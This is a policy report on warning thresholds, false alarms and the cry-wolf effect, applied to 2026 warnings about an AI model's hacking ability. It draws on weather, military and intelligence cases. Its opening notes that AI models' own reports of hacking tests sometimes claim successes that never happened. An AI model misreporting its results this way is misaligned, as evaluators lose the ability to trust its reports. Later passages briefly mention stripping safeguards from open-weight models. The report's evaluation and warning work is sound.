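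Defended ranges raise the same problem as budgets. A fixed set of automated defences would allow comparison between models, while occasional exercises with skilled human defenders would give a better idea of the real danger. Booz Allen scored models using network logs and intrusion sensors rather than the models' own reports. This was sensible because such reports sometimes include successes that did not happen.

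Developers will not publish everything. In its study of Anthropic, METR let the company redact confidential information but kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and to say whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. A similar agreement could cover hacking tests. A company could announce that a checkpoint was eight months ahead of the forecast without revealing how it trained the model or which flaws the model found. It should also announce results that are on trend, because otherwise outsiders could not tell whether silence meant no jump or no test.

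## When to raise an alarm and what false alarms cost

Someone with a worrying test result must decide whether it is serious enough to warn others. Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s from work on radar, separates two influences on that decision. One is how well the evidence distinguishes real threats from harmless events, and the other is the threshold, which is how strong the evidence must be before the observer raises an alarm. Unless the evidence improves, observers can miss fewer threats only by lowering the threshold, which produces more false alarms.

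In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) asked volunteers to decide whether to salt a town's roads on nights when frost was possible. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, LeClerc's 2014 doctoral dissertation, appears to describe the same experiment in detail. Salting cost $1,000, and a freeze on untreated roads cost $5,000. Over 60 simulated nights, 18 of them freezing, a computer advised each volunteer when to salt. Everyone received the same forecasts, but the computer's threshold for recommending salt differed between groups.

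| Chance of frost at which the computer advised salting | Alarms | False alarms | Missed freezes | Cost of always following the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 0 | $56,000 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 2 | $55,000 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 6 | $60,000 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 11 | $70,000 |

Raising the threshold from 10% to 40% removed 30 false alarms but added 11 missed freezes. The 20% threshold cost the least, even though nearly two-thirds of its alarms were false.

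American tornado forecasters have made a similar trade-off. In recent years they have issued fewer false warnings but missed more tornadoes and given shorter notice. A specialist quoted in the Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* says their skill has not changed and they now use "a higher threshold for warning".

### Where to set the threshold

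Let *p* be the probability of the threat, *C* the cost of a false alarm, and *L* the cost of a miss, meaning the extra harm people suffer because nobody warned them. The expected cost of warning is (1 − *p*)*C*, and the expected cost of staying silent is *pL*. Warning is therefore better when *pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which simplifies to *p* > *C*/(*C* + *L*). In the icy roads example, *C* is $1,000 and *L* is $4,000 rather than $5,000, because a town that had prepared for the freeze would still have paid for the salt. The threshold is therefore 20%, as in the table.

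If *L* is nine times *C*, the threshold is 10%. A forecaster who puts the chance of a jump in AI hacking ability at 27%, as in the earlier example of a single indicator, should therefore warn, and will be wrong about 73% of the time. That sounds like a terrible record, but American tornado warnings do no better. About 75% of them are false alarms, according to Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*

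Israel Tal, Israel's deputy chief of staff, used the same reasoning just before the October 1973 war. According to Jewish Virtual Library's *The Yom Kippur War*, he told his superior that calling up the reserves needlessly would waste money and spoil people's holiday, but failing to call them up could end in disaster. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (Copple, 2024) criticises military planning that relies on getting a clear warning. By the formula, a government that waits until it is 95% sure treats a false alarm as 19 times as bad as a miss.

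False alarms can still be expensive. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimates that Americans spent 234 million person-hours a year under tornado warnings between 1996 and 2004, worth $2.7 billion a year. If three-quarters of those warnings were false, false alarms cost about $2 billion a year. According to Small Wars Journal, a government that acts on a false warning of war can lose diplomatic standing as well as money.

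*L* also depends on what people can do with a warning. If a response to an AI warning would prevent only a third of the damage, *L* falls from nine times *C* to three times *C*, and the threshold rises to 25%. The forecaster at 27% should still warn, but is only two percentage points above the threshold.

### Cry wolf and the alarms before October 1973

The formula treats every alarm separately, but people remember earlier ones. *Cry Wolf* (1984), by the Israeli psychologist Shlomo Breznitz, examines how a false alarm makes the next one less believable.

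This loss of belief adds to the cost of a false alarm, so it raises the threshold. Assume again that *L* is nine times *C*, and that another real threat is certain to follow. If one false alarm makes officials 10 percentage points less likely to act on the next real warning, the cost of a false alarm nearly doubles and the threshold rises from 10% to about 17%. The forecaster at 27% should stay silent only if a single false alarm would lower that likelihood by more than about 26 points. Even this calculation overstates the case for silence, because misses also damage trust. One study that Lim and colleagues review found that both false alarms and missed tornadoes reduced trust in the National Weather Service.

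Michael Handel, a scholar of surprise who taught at the US Naval War College, described two more ways in which warnings go wrong. In his risk paradox, a very risky attack seems unlikely, so the victim does not prepare for it, which makes the attack less risky. Military Strategy Magazine's *Michael Handel, October 7, and the Theory of Surprise* uses this paradox to explain why Israeli officers dismissed the Hamas plan they had obtained. Handel also described the self-negating prophecy, in which a country mobilises after a warning and the enemy notices and calls off the attack. Even years later, it may be hard to tell whether the mobilisation was necessary.

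Israel had two alarms in the year before the October war. In November 1972, sources of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, reported that President Sadat had ordered Egypt's army to open fire at the end of December. Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, put the chance that Egypt would try to cross the Suez Canal at "close to zero". According to Israel State Archives' *December 1972*, Prime Minister Golda Meir was less sure, but news later arrived that Sadat had dropped the plan for the time being.

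The following spring, reports indicated that Egypt would attack in mid-May. Against Zeira's advice, Defence Minister Moshe Dayan and the chief of staff, David Elazar, readied the army in an operation called Blue-White, but Egypt did not attack.

Israelis took this for a false alarm, but QOSHE's *How onetime rising star Eli Zeira’s successive miscalculations cost his country* (2025), a reprinted Times of Israel column, reports that Sadat had meant to attack in May and postponed the war because President Assad of Syria wanted time to absorb new Soviet weapons. If so, the warning was right about Egypt's intention and wrong about the date. It was also not a self-negating prophecy, because Blue-White did not cause the delay.

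Delays like this are common. CIA's *Strategic Warning* cites a study of 162 attacks with a planned date, of which about 44% started late and about 51% started on time. An analyst who knew the planned date of every attack would have seemed wrong nearly half the time.

The May alarm raised the standing of Zeira, the person who was most wrong about Sadat. Insiders praised him as the one general who had kept calm, and neither Dayan nor Elazar would readily challenge his assessments. The army's leaders still heeded some warnings in October. *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War* (Even, 2019) notes that Elazar put the regular army on high alert the day before the attack. But he first recommended a full mobilisation at five o'clock on the morning of the war. It is unclear how much the May alarm contributed to that delay, because the assumption that Egypt would wait for better aircraft could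 have caused it alone.

### How strong the cry-wolf effect is

The best evidence comes from weather warnings, because there are thousands of them. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared deaths and injuries from American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in places with different false-alarm ratios, the share of warnings that no tornado followed. Other things being equal, a one-standard-deviation increase in the ratio raised expected deaths by 12 to 29% and injuries by 14 to 32%. Longer notice saved lives, and that effect was about as large as the effect of false alarms. Simmons and Sutter therefore doubted that forecasters could reduce casualties by raising or lowering their threshold for issuing a warning.

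That study measured casualties, not whether people took shelter. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, interviewed people within a month of a tornado warning. People in counties with higher false alarm ratios were less likely to have done anything to protect themselves. By a rough calculation from their results, a ratio ten percentage points higher went with about 18% lower odds of acting.

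Yet about 65% of the same people rated the frequency of false alarms at only one or two on a ten-point scale, although more than half of warnings were false in most of the areas. The ratings also had little relation to the actual share of false warnings in each person's county. This is odd if remembering false alarms is what makes people less likely to act. Counties with many false alarms may differ in some other way that makes people less likely to act. Trainor and colleagues urged caution about the result.

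Lim and colleagues surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States and compared their answers with local records. The share of a county's warnings that were false alarms did not predict whether people had taken protective action, and those who thought false alarms were frequent were more likely to have done so. However, the average share in these counties was almost 90%, so the survey provides little evidence about places where warnings are usually right.

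The road-salting experiment avoids the problem of differing counties, since LeClerc assigned the false alarms. Among the 354 psychology students in the analysis, those whose advice had the most false alarms made the worst decisions and trusted the advice least. But raising the threshold from 20% to 30% made no measurable difference to trust, to decisions or to how closely people followed the advice. At 40%, where false alarms were rarest, people followed the advice less, perhaps because it had missed so many freezes.

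Repetition can weaken the response even without false alarms. Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak (2023), in *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine*, tracked the movements of 17 million mobile devices around more than 3,000 air-raid alerts. People moved quickly to shelter in the first months of the war and much less by the summer of 2022. The decline was largest where people had recently spent a long time under alert, and neither false alarms nor a switch to sheltering at home explained it. The researchers estimate that responses to the alerts prevented 35 to 45% of civilian casualties, and that a sustained response would have prevented 8 to 15% of the later casualties.

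None of these results suggests that one false alarm reduces the later response by anything like 26 percentage points, so fear of a false alarm is a poor reason to stay silent at 27%. But households get many warnings from a public weather service with nothing to sell. A finance minister may hear only one serious warning about AI hacking in a year, from a company that benefits from the attention, so a single mistake could matter much more. *False Alarm Effects in Early Warnings for Emergency Vehicles* partly supports this worry. It reports an experiment in which drivers who had received a false alarm were slower to move over for an emergency vehicle, though two false alarms were no worse than one.

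### GPT-2 and the charge that Mythos was marketing

The best-known supposed false alarm in AI dates from February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of writing for several paragraphs. OpenAI published a small version but withheld the largest one, citing the risk of fake news, impersonation and spam. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

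OpenAI called this decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. Press reports turned it into a story about an AI "too dangerous to release", and many people remember it that way. But OpenAI had given no probability of harm, no deadline and no test that would show whether it was right. Nobody could show that the caution had been justified, and when the full release did no obvious damage, the company was easy to mock.

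People who doubted Anthropic in 2026 could point to GPT-2, which OpenAI had also withheld after calling it dangerous. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had been one of the researchers behind GPT-2. The comparison is a fair reason to ask for evidence but a weak reason to reject what Anthropic provided, which differed from OpenAI's evidence. In 2019 OpenAI had samples of text and a guess about how people might misuse such text. Anthropic had working exploits for real software, whose developers could confirm the flaws, and the AI Security Institute tested the model independently.

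Sceptics had a better argument based on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to Epoch AI, they pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests, and that no catastrophe had followed GPT-5.5's launch. The first point became weaker once harder tests showed a difference between the two models.

A few weeks without a catastrophe are also weak evidence that a model is harmless. Someone undecided in April might have put the chance that models of this kind were dangerous at 50%. If a dangerous model had a 10% chance of causing a visible catastrophe by mid-June, and a harmless one a 1% chance, the absence of a catastrophe should have lowered that estimate only to about 48%. Anyone who had predicted disaster within weeks should have changed their mind much more.

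Some defenders of Anthropic, such as foxphilip in *5 Takes on Mythos*, argued that no harm had occurred because the company had restricted access to Mythos. This may be true, but anyone could say the same of a harmless model, and it does not apply to GPT-5.5. Patching is a better explanation because it leaves records. In Handel's self-negating prophecy, the enemy's plan may disappear along with the attack. Patching a flaw also prevents an attack, but it does not change what the model can do, and investigators can still check whether the flaw was real.

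foxphilip also doubted that a company in fierce competition would give up the income from a very expensive model just to create hype. That makes pure invention less likely, though a restricted release may only delay the income, and publicity has a value of its own.

Some security specialists accepted that Mythos was capable but objected to the alarm about it. Elze (2026), in *Mythos, Memory Loss, and the Part InfoSec Keeps Missing*, called it "legitimately impressive" but argued that most organisations are breached through stolen passwords, phishing and old flaws they never fixed. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warned that defenders who fixate on AI-discovered flaws risk "preparing for the wrong fight". It noted that 82% of the intrusions detected in 2025 involved no malware.

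This is an argument about *C*, since a false alarm could divert money from ordinary defences. But Elze and CSIS both recommend faster patching and dividing networks so that an intruder cannot move through them easily. Those measures would also help against Mythos, so acting on the warning would not have been very wasteful even if the warning had been wrong. CSIS's description of autonomous AI attacks as "largely aspirational" was accurate only until the Hugging Face break-in in July.

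Later evidence has settled the dispute about ability in Anthropic's favour. Epoch AI's index put Mythos Preview well ahead of the trend, and newer models have gone further. The announcement may also have been marketing, since a company can profit from a true warning. The claim about harm is harder to judge because no probability from Anthropic's private briefings has become public, so outsiders can't score the warning's accuracy.

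### Making false alarms less costly

Officials can choose responses between doing nothing and doing everything. Each response has its own values of *C* and *L*, and therefore its own threshold. The ratios below are invented to illustrate this.

| Response | *L* divided by *C* | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Brief officials and request more tests | 49 | 2% |
| Speed up patching of systems exposed to the internet | 9 | 10% |
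| Take important services offline | 1 | 50% |

At 27%, a government should do the first two and not the third. Elazar's alert of 5 October 1973 was a graded response like this, though the intermediate step was not enough. Alert levels also tend to stay high, because an official who lowers one takes the blame if something then happens. The colour-coded terrorism scale that the United States introduced in 2002 never fell to either of its two lowest levels. The system that replaced it in 2011 gives each alert an end date.

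If a warning has an end date, its issuer must either renew it with fresh reasons or let it lapse, which should reduce the kind of fatigue that built up in Ukraine. The date should allow for delays, because many planned attacks start late. A company that expects a dangerous model in April might let its warning run until September. Ukraine's experience also suggests having a second kind of alert that is used less often. People's response was nearly twice as large on days when the government added a special nationwide message, although the danger may also have been greater on those days.

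Stating the probability has the best experimental support. Some of LeClerc's participants saw the chance of frost alongside the computer's advice. At the 20% threshold, they made better decisions than people who saw only the advice, closing nearly half the gap between that group and the best possible choices. They also followed the advice more closely. The participants were students deciding when to salt imaginary roads, so the results may not carry over to ministers. But ministers have even more need of the probability, because different ministries face different costs. "Low probability", the phrase Israeli intelligence used in October 1973, could mean 2% or 20%, and with *L* at nine times *C*, only the higher figure would justify a call-up.

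A published record of past warnings would show whether an issuer's 27% can be trusted. It would have to include the misses and the quiet periods as well as the alarms. Readers would need to see many warnings before judging, because even if a forecaster's probabilities are exactly right, there is an 11% chance that seven warnings in a row at 27% will all turn out to be false alarms. When a warning does fail, the issuer should explain why. Mackie (2023), in *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations*, a briefing from University College London, advises that people who understand the reason for a false alarm usually respond just as well to the next warning. In the interviews by Trainor and colleagues, 35% of people described a false alarm as a warning given without good cause, and the weather service had no routine way of telling them when there had been good cause.

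The most useful change AI companies could make is to state in advance what would prove a warning wrong, with separate conditions for ability and for harm. In April 2026 Anthropic could have said that its claim about ability would fail if independent testers with the same access could not produce working exploits at a similar rate within a month. For harm, it could have named a date by which it expected attackers to be using flaws found by AI, once models of similar ability were widely available. Anthropic did publish hashes of its undisclosed findings, which partly allow others to check its claim about ability, but they cannot show whether it was right about what attackers would do.

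## Why warned officials act or fail to act

A warning with a sensible threshold and a clear probability achieves nothing if the people who receive it wait. Richard Betts thinks this is usually why surprise attacks succeed. In *Surprise Attack* (1982), he argued that most victims had plenty of warning, but their political leaders did not believe it. Stalin had abundant evidence in 1941 that Germany would invade, but thought he could avert an attack by avoiding defensive measures that Hitler might find provocative.

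### Why waiting seems reasonable

Mobilising an army is expensive, and it may wreck negotiations or frighten the other side into attacking. The evidence is also usually ambiguous, so a leader who asks for more looks prudent.

Suppose a false alarm would mean a loss of 10, being caught unprepared would mean a loss of 40, and the chance of an attack is 30%. The expected loss is 7 if the leader mobilises now and 12 if the leader never mobilises. But the leader could also wait a week for clearer evidence. If a planned attack has a 10% chance of coming within that week, the expected loss from waiting is only 1.2. Waiting is then the best choice, provided the evidence does become clear. If it doesn't, the same reasoning will lead the leader to wait another week, and then another, until the attack comes.

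Copple, writing for the US Army War College, argues that clear evidence often never arrives. When a group of American planners tried to define "unambiguous warning", they debated for more than 90 minutes and ended up disagreeing more than when they started. Israel's plans in 1973 assumed 48 hours of such warning, so Egypt only needed to create enough doubt to delay Israel's call-up, not hide its preparations completely. Two days before attacking, Egypt appeared to send home 20,000 reservists. Copple wants military plans to start from ambiguous warning, based on whether an adversary is in a position to attack.

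The weakness of this advice is that every year an adversary may be in a position to attack, as Egypt was during its exercises. The advice works best when governments can take cheap precautions early. It suits AI hacking fairly well, because faster patching is useful even if the warning is wrong, and because there may be no last-minute sign like the field hospitals that Russia set up near Ukraine's border days before invading.

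### Dahl's case for specific intelligence

Erik Dahl puts more weight on the quality of the warning. His 2008 policy brief for the Belfer Center, *Preventing Terrorist Attacks*, examined plots that American authorities had foiled. In 1993, for example, a group planned to bomb the United Nations headquarters and two New York tunnels. The FBI had an informant in the group, and agents arrested the men while they were mixing fuel and fertiliser. Dahl found that success in such cases required precise intelligence about a particular plot and officials who were willing to listen. He thought that broad strategic warnings, more imagination and reorganised agencies would do little to stop the next attack. He later applied the same two conditions to military cases, including Midway, in *Intelligence and Surprise Attack*.

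The New York agencies had failed to prevent the World Trade Center bombing only months earlier. According to Dahl, that attack made investigators look for similar groups and made senior officials listen to what they found. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to prevent the first attack of a new kind.

Foiled plots are also a biased sample. Police need evidence against particular people before they can arrest them, so almost any plot they break up involves specific intelligence. Such cases can't show whether a broad warning would have persuaded airlines to fit stronger cockpit doors.

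### The summer of 2001

The record of the 9/11 Commission, the official American inquiry, partly supports both scholars. On 25 January 2001 Richard Clarke, the White House's counterterrorism coordinator, asked for an urgent cabinet-level meeting on al-Qaeda. It did not take place until 4 September, a delay Betts would expect. *Beyond the binary* (Ikani, 2025) adds that leaders had centred their security policy on missile defence and were not receptive to warnings about terrorists.

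In June and July, intelligence agencies reported that al-Qaeda was planning a spectacular attack, most likely abroad. The government closed its embassy in Yemen and moved warships out of port in Bahrain, but did much less at home. On 6 August President Bush received a briefing titled "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US", which mentioned possible preparations for hijackings but gave no date, target or plan. As Dahl would predict, officials acted when the warnings indicated where to act.

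More specific clues existed, but they didn't reach the president. In July 2001 an FBI agent in Phoenix suggested that Osama bin Laden might be sending students to American flying schools. In August agents in Minnesota arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, an extremist who was learning to fly a jumbo jet. Nobody can say whether combining these clues would have exposed the September 11 plot. The leaders' delay and the lack of detail both mattered, but so did the failure to pass information on. Neither Betts's explanation, that leaders disbelieve warnings, nor Dahl's, that they lack specific intelligence, fully covers that failure.

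### Similar evidence and different judgements over Ukraine

The intelligence before Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 was unusually specific. According to Gustafson, Lomas and Wagner (2024), in *Intelligence warning in the Ukraine war, Autumn 2021*, American agencies had concluded by October 2021 that a major attack was likely. By December they thought Russia had 70,000 troops near the border and could deploy up to 175,000. Later they saw Russia moving blood supplies forward. American and British leaders accepted the warning and used the time to send weapons and organise allies.

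French military intelligence also followed the build-up closely. It thought that conquering Ukraine would have a "monstrous cost" and that Russia had other options. It was right about the cost but wrong to assume that Vladimir Putin would see it the same way. It changed its mind only when allies shared intelligence on the evening before the invasion. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service, who was in Kyiv when the invasion began, had reportedly told the CIA's director that it was not going to happen.

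Past mistakes made the American warning less persuasive. Ikani cites the false claims about Iraqi weapons and Washington's surprise at the fall of Kabul in 2021, and quotes a French insider who said American intelligence seemed "prone to political manipulation". Officials also predicted attacks for 20 January and 16 February that did not happen.

President Zelensky had further reasons to play the warning down. Talk of war was frightening investors, at an estimated cost of more than $15 billion, and he later said that panic would have made Ukraine easier to conquer. His public doubts therefore don't reliably show what he believed, although one of his intelligence advisers also thought until the end that Putin was bluffing. Ukraine made some preparations, but it expected the main attack in the east, and Russian troops around Kyiv initially outnumbered the defenders by 12 to one.

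Gustafson and colleagues apply Dahl's conditions and find that the Western warning met them. But precise intelligence was not enough in Paris, Berlin and Kyiv, which supports Betts's view. Even leaders who accepted the warning may have held back. Engelsberg Ideas' *Knowing Russia was going to invade Ukraine was not enough* argues that they did not fully believe it, so they prepared to respond to an invasion without jointly considering what would prevent one. It is doubtful that anything short of war would have stopped Putin.

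### Grading a warning

Strategic Studies Quarterly's *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* repeats an old joke among intelligence officers that every event is either an operational success or an intelligence failure. Ikani proposes replacing such verdicts with separate grades for analysis, communication and political reception, each with five levels: full success, near success, moderate, significant failure and complete failure.

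Ikani treats the American warning over Ukraine as a success, although it did not prevent the war. The other grades below apply the same scale roughly.

| Case | Analysis | Communication | Political reception |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2001 | Moderate: agencies knew the threat but not the plot | Significant failure: clues stayed in FBI offices | Moderate abroad, significant failure at home |
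| United States and Britain, 2021–22 | Near success: right about the invasion, wrong about dates and Ukraine's resistance | Full success | Full success |
| France and Germany, 2021–22 | Moderate: they saw the build-up but misjudged Putin | Near success: allies warned them directly | Significant failure |
| Ukraine, 2021–22 | Moderate: it misjudged the main direction of attack | Near success | Moderate: it prepared, but late |

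The grades show that the governments needed different remedies. More intelligence about Russian troops would not have helped France much, for example, while better sharing of intelligence might have helped the FBI. But the grades are matters of judgement. Ikani counts a warning as politically successful if leaders consider it on its merits and then reject it, so someone who thinks France did that would give it a higher grade. American analysts also expected Kyiv to fall within days, so a judge who cared more about the course of the war than its outbreak would give them a lower grade.

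### What makes a warning persuasive

Leaders rationally consider who is warning them as well as what the warning says. Suppose a company would issue an alarming warning 90% of the time when a danger is real and 50% of the time when it isn't. An official who thought the danger was 10% likely should raise that estimate to only about 17% after hearing the warning. If an independent tester then gets a result that is ten times as likely when the danger is real as when it isn't, the estimate should rise to 67%. A warner with a commercial interest therefore needs evidence that other people can check.

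Details help because they make a bluff or an exercise less plausible. Russia might have moved tanks to frighten Ukraine, but it had little reason to bring blood supplies for a bluff. Details also show people what to do. A warning about AI hacking ability usually can't specify an attacker, a target or a date, as Dahl would like, but it can identify a flaw in a particular program and include the patch. The recipient can then act even if they remain unsure about the wider danger.

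Somebody also has to be responsible for acting. The Cipher Brief's *Why Correct Intelligence Often Fails* argues that a warning is just a briefing unless it has a named owner. The National Intelligence University's (2024) principles of warning also require that decision-makers have enough time to choose a response and carry it out. Washington's final message on the morning of 7 December 1941 probably came too late to help Pearl Harbor.

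Vague words can undermine an otherwise good warning. In 1951 Sherman Kent's office at the CIA wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". When asked what this meant, Kent said the odds were about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. He then questioned the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase, and found that their estimates ranged from 20% to 80%. An official who read the phrase as 20% and one who read it as 80% could reasonably have made opposite decisions about preparing. In a 1964 essay Kent proposed tying such words to numerical ranges, so that "probable" would mean about 75%, give or take 12 points. The British scale that the NCSC uses works in much the same way.

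The National Intelligence University says that warning should focus on "possibilities over probabilities", which seems to conflict with Kent's approach. The advice is sensible if it stops analysts from ignoring unlikely disasters, but numerical probabilities are useful for those disasters too. An official can easily dismiss a warning that an attack is "possible", whereas a 5% chance of a loss 30 times the cost of preparing is a strong argument for action.

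### Deciding which lone warners to hear

Richard Clarke returned to the problem in *Warnings* (2017), a book he wrote with R. P. Eddy, another former White House official. They studied experts who were ignored but turned out to be right, such as Harry Markopolos, who spent years telling American regulators that the financier Bernard Madoff was a fraud. From these cases they drew up a test for judging lone warners. A warner deserves attention if he or she is a proven expert who reasons from data. The case for listening is stronger if the danger has no precedent, if nobody clearly has the job of dealing with it, and if critics object without answering the evidence.

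The test is weak because Clarke and Eddy built it from people who were right. Many experts with data and a strong sense of duty have predicted disasters that never came, and few people write books about them. The real rates are unknown, but suppose 50 of 1,000 such warnings are correct, and the test selects 80% of the correct ones and 20% of the rest. It would select 40 correct warnings and 190 mistaken ones, so only 17% of those selected would be right. That is good enough for deciding whom to investigate, but not when to mobilise.

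Counting rejection in a warner's favour is also somewhat perverse, since cranks are often rejected. In March 2026, Anthropic would easily have passed on expertise and data. But the test gives more weight to the critics' interests than to the warner's, and sceptics' main doubts about Anthropic concerned its interests.

### Who heard what in the spring of 2026

The March briefings are the least documented part of the episode. Axios reported that "top government officials" had heard from Anthropic, but it did not name the officials or their departments. In an unpublished blog post that Fortune obtained, Anthropic called the model "far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" and said it expected a wave of similar models.

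As reported, the warning was clear about hacking ability but did not include a probability of harm, the likely targets or a measure for officials to take. The private briefings may have included all three. Axios advised companies to warn employees about using AI agents unsupervised. That advice was reasonable but had little to do with the main defence against a model like Mythos, which was to patch software before attackers could exploit it.

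On 7 April, the day Anthropic announced the model, Bessent and Powell met the heads of Wall Street banks. They may have known about the model for weeks and acted only once the news was public, which would fit Betts's argument. Or they may have learned about it late and moved very quickly, in which case the fault lay in communication. The public record doesn't show which happened. Financial regulators had an advantage over most departments because they could gather the leaders of the most important firms in one room.

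Finance officials from other countries were still asking basic questions in mid-April. The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint statement in June. By then OpenAI had been selling a model with hacking skills similar to those of Mythos for weeks. The statement came too late to warn governments about Mythos, but it could help them prepare for later models.

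On Ikani's scale, the analysis behind the warning about AI hacking ability was a near success. Communication was moderate at best, because the warning reached some officials early but others learned of it from the news. Political reception was fairly good after 7 April, but nobody outside government can grade the earlier reception.

### Obstacles to belief

Anthropic was in a bad position to persuade the American government. Its contract negotiations with the Pentagon had broken down early in the year over autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, according to IST, and the government had then ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology. An official who already distrusted the company could read the briefings as an attempt to show that Washington needed the company. But the warning was also partly against the company's interest, because telling officials that a product is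 dangerous invites them to regulate it.

The technical evidence was strong but hard for a non-specialist to interpret. A minister who heard that a model had written 181 working Firefox exploits would need to know how few its predecessor had written and how closely the test resembled an attack on an ordinary browser. The government employed people who could explain this, and Meserole told Congress in June that many leading developers already had voluntary channels to the government, including to CAISI, its testing centre. Getting that expertise to the officials who had to decide was harder.

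Meserole also told Congress that policymakers' awareness of the trend in AI hacking had been "relatively low". Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, however, said that the Defense Department already knew AI was important but had yet to "get out of bed". He was speaking in ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in July 2025, nine months before Mythos. He said officials were putting off work on cyber defence because they expected some future superintelligence to change everything anyway. He recalled that in the 1990s some officers on the Joint Staff had wanted to delay vaccinating troops against anthrax until there was a vaccine against every biological threat.

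Both may be right, because an official can know that AI is important without knowing that the length of hacking tasks it can do is doubling every few months. Danzig himself complained that senior officials had far too little real expertise. Officials with only the general awareness he described would agree with a warning but be unsure what to do about it.

### What national security professionals say

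The IST survey of September 2026 is the best evidence so far of how officials see the problem. Of its 111 respondents, 87% had worked for the American government, typically for about ten years. Asked about the biggest gaps in defending against AI threats, 59% chose the speed of response, 48% legal and regulatory frameworks, and 38% coordination between government and industry. All three gaps concern acting on a warning more than detecting a threat.

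In written answers, many respondents said their community underestimated the pace of AI. "We are fighting the war of 2023 still," one wrote. Others worried that officials without technical training had to rely on companies' claims and could not tell "promotional hype from technical reality". Some noted that there was no agreed procedure for turning a warning sign into a decision. Not all respondents agreed, and one thought leaders had focused too much on risk.

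The survey's respondents are poor stand-ins for the busy generalists who receive most warnings, because 93% had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. All were based in the United States. IST sent 350 invitations through professional networks and also took suggestions from participants, so people who already cared about AI were more likely to take part. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, supported the survey. The written question asked for the most significant gap in the community's understanding of AI, which assumed that there was one. IST did not count how many people gave each answer.

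The biggest limitation of IST's answers for judging the spring of 2026 is their timing. IST collected them between 30 April and 15 July, after the Mythos announcement had made almost everyone in the field think about slow responses. A respondent who complained in June that the government was behind may have thought in February that it was keeping up.

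## How much time a warning buys

Respondents to IST's survey named speed of response as a gap more often than any other. Defenders need to respond before exposure, the moment when attackers can first use the new ability. Usable lead time is the time between the warning and exposure, minus the time defenders need to respond. If a warning comes 60 days before exposure and the response takes 20 days, defenders have 40 days to spare. If the response takes 90 days, usable lead time is minus 30 days, and defenses will be ready 30 days too late even though the warning was right and defenders acted on it at once. A leader who waits two weeks for clearer evidence reduces usable lead time by two weeks.

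### The intervals of 2026

| Event | Date | Days from the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic starts using Mythos Preview internally | 24 February | −42 |
| Anthropic is briefing American officials | By 10 March on Nolan's account, by 29 March at the latest | −28 to −9 |
| Public announcement | 7 April | 0 |
| British tests show GPT-5.5 close behind | 30 April | 23 |
| Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards, to the public | 9 June | 63 |
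| The Chinese company Z.ai publishes the weights of GLM-5.3 | 28 August | 143 |
| Its rival Moonshot publishes the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro | November | About 210 |

In April Anthropic estimated that another company would need six to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking skills, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers*. The Council on Foreign Relations repeated a report that OpenAI was about six months behind. The British results for GPT-5.5 came out after 23 days. Anthropic knew its own model well but had to guess about its rival's. Anyone who planned around even the low end of its estimate had over five months less than they expected.

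That near match exposed people to different attackers at different times, because OpenAI put strict safeguards on the public version of GPT-5.5 and gave a less restricted version only to vetted defenders. A state that could steal a model might have had it in the spring, while a criminal with ordinary skills had to get around the safeguards or wait. The release of a comparable open-weight model ends the wait for almost everyone, because users can remove its safeguards and nobody can recall it.

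### How far open-weight models trail

In July 2026 UK AISI estimated how far open-weight models lagged behind closed ones in hacking ability. It matched each leading open-weight model with closed models that did about as well on its hacking tests, then counted the months between their releases. It used 70 of its 96 short tasks, so that it could compare the results with older ones, and allowed five attempts at each. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, both released four months earlier, in February. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was five months behind. On the simulated corporate network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The institute concluded that open-weight models trailed by four to seven months, compared with six to ten for models released between January and September 2025.

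The estimate is rough because only eight of the 70 tasks were at expert level and the institute had few cyber ranges to compare. It also made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. The institute cautioned that the result could not predict whether open-weight developers would reproduce Mythos Preview's jump.

If open-weight models caught up with the same lag, one of equal ability would appear between early August and early November 2026. With the older lag, it would have appeared between October 2026 and February 2027.

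GLM-5.3 arrived early in the first window. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that Z.ai announced the model on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks because it had become better at finding flaws than the company intended. The model needs at least 217 gigabytes of memory, more than an ordinary computer has, but attackers can rent suitable machines.

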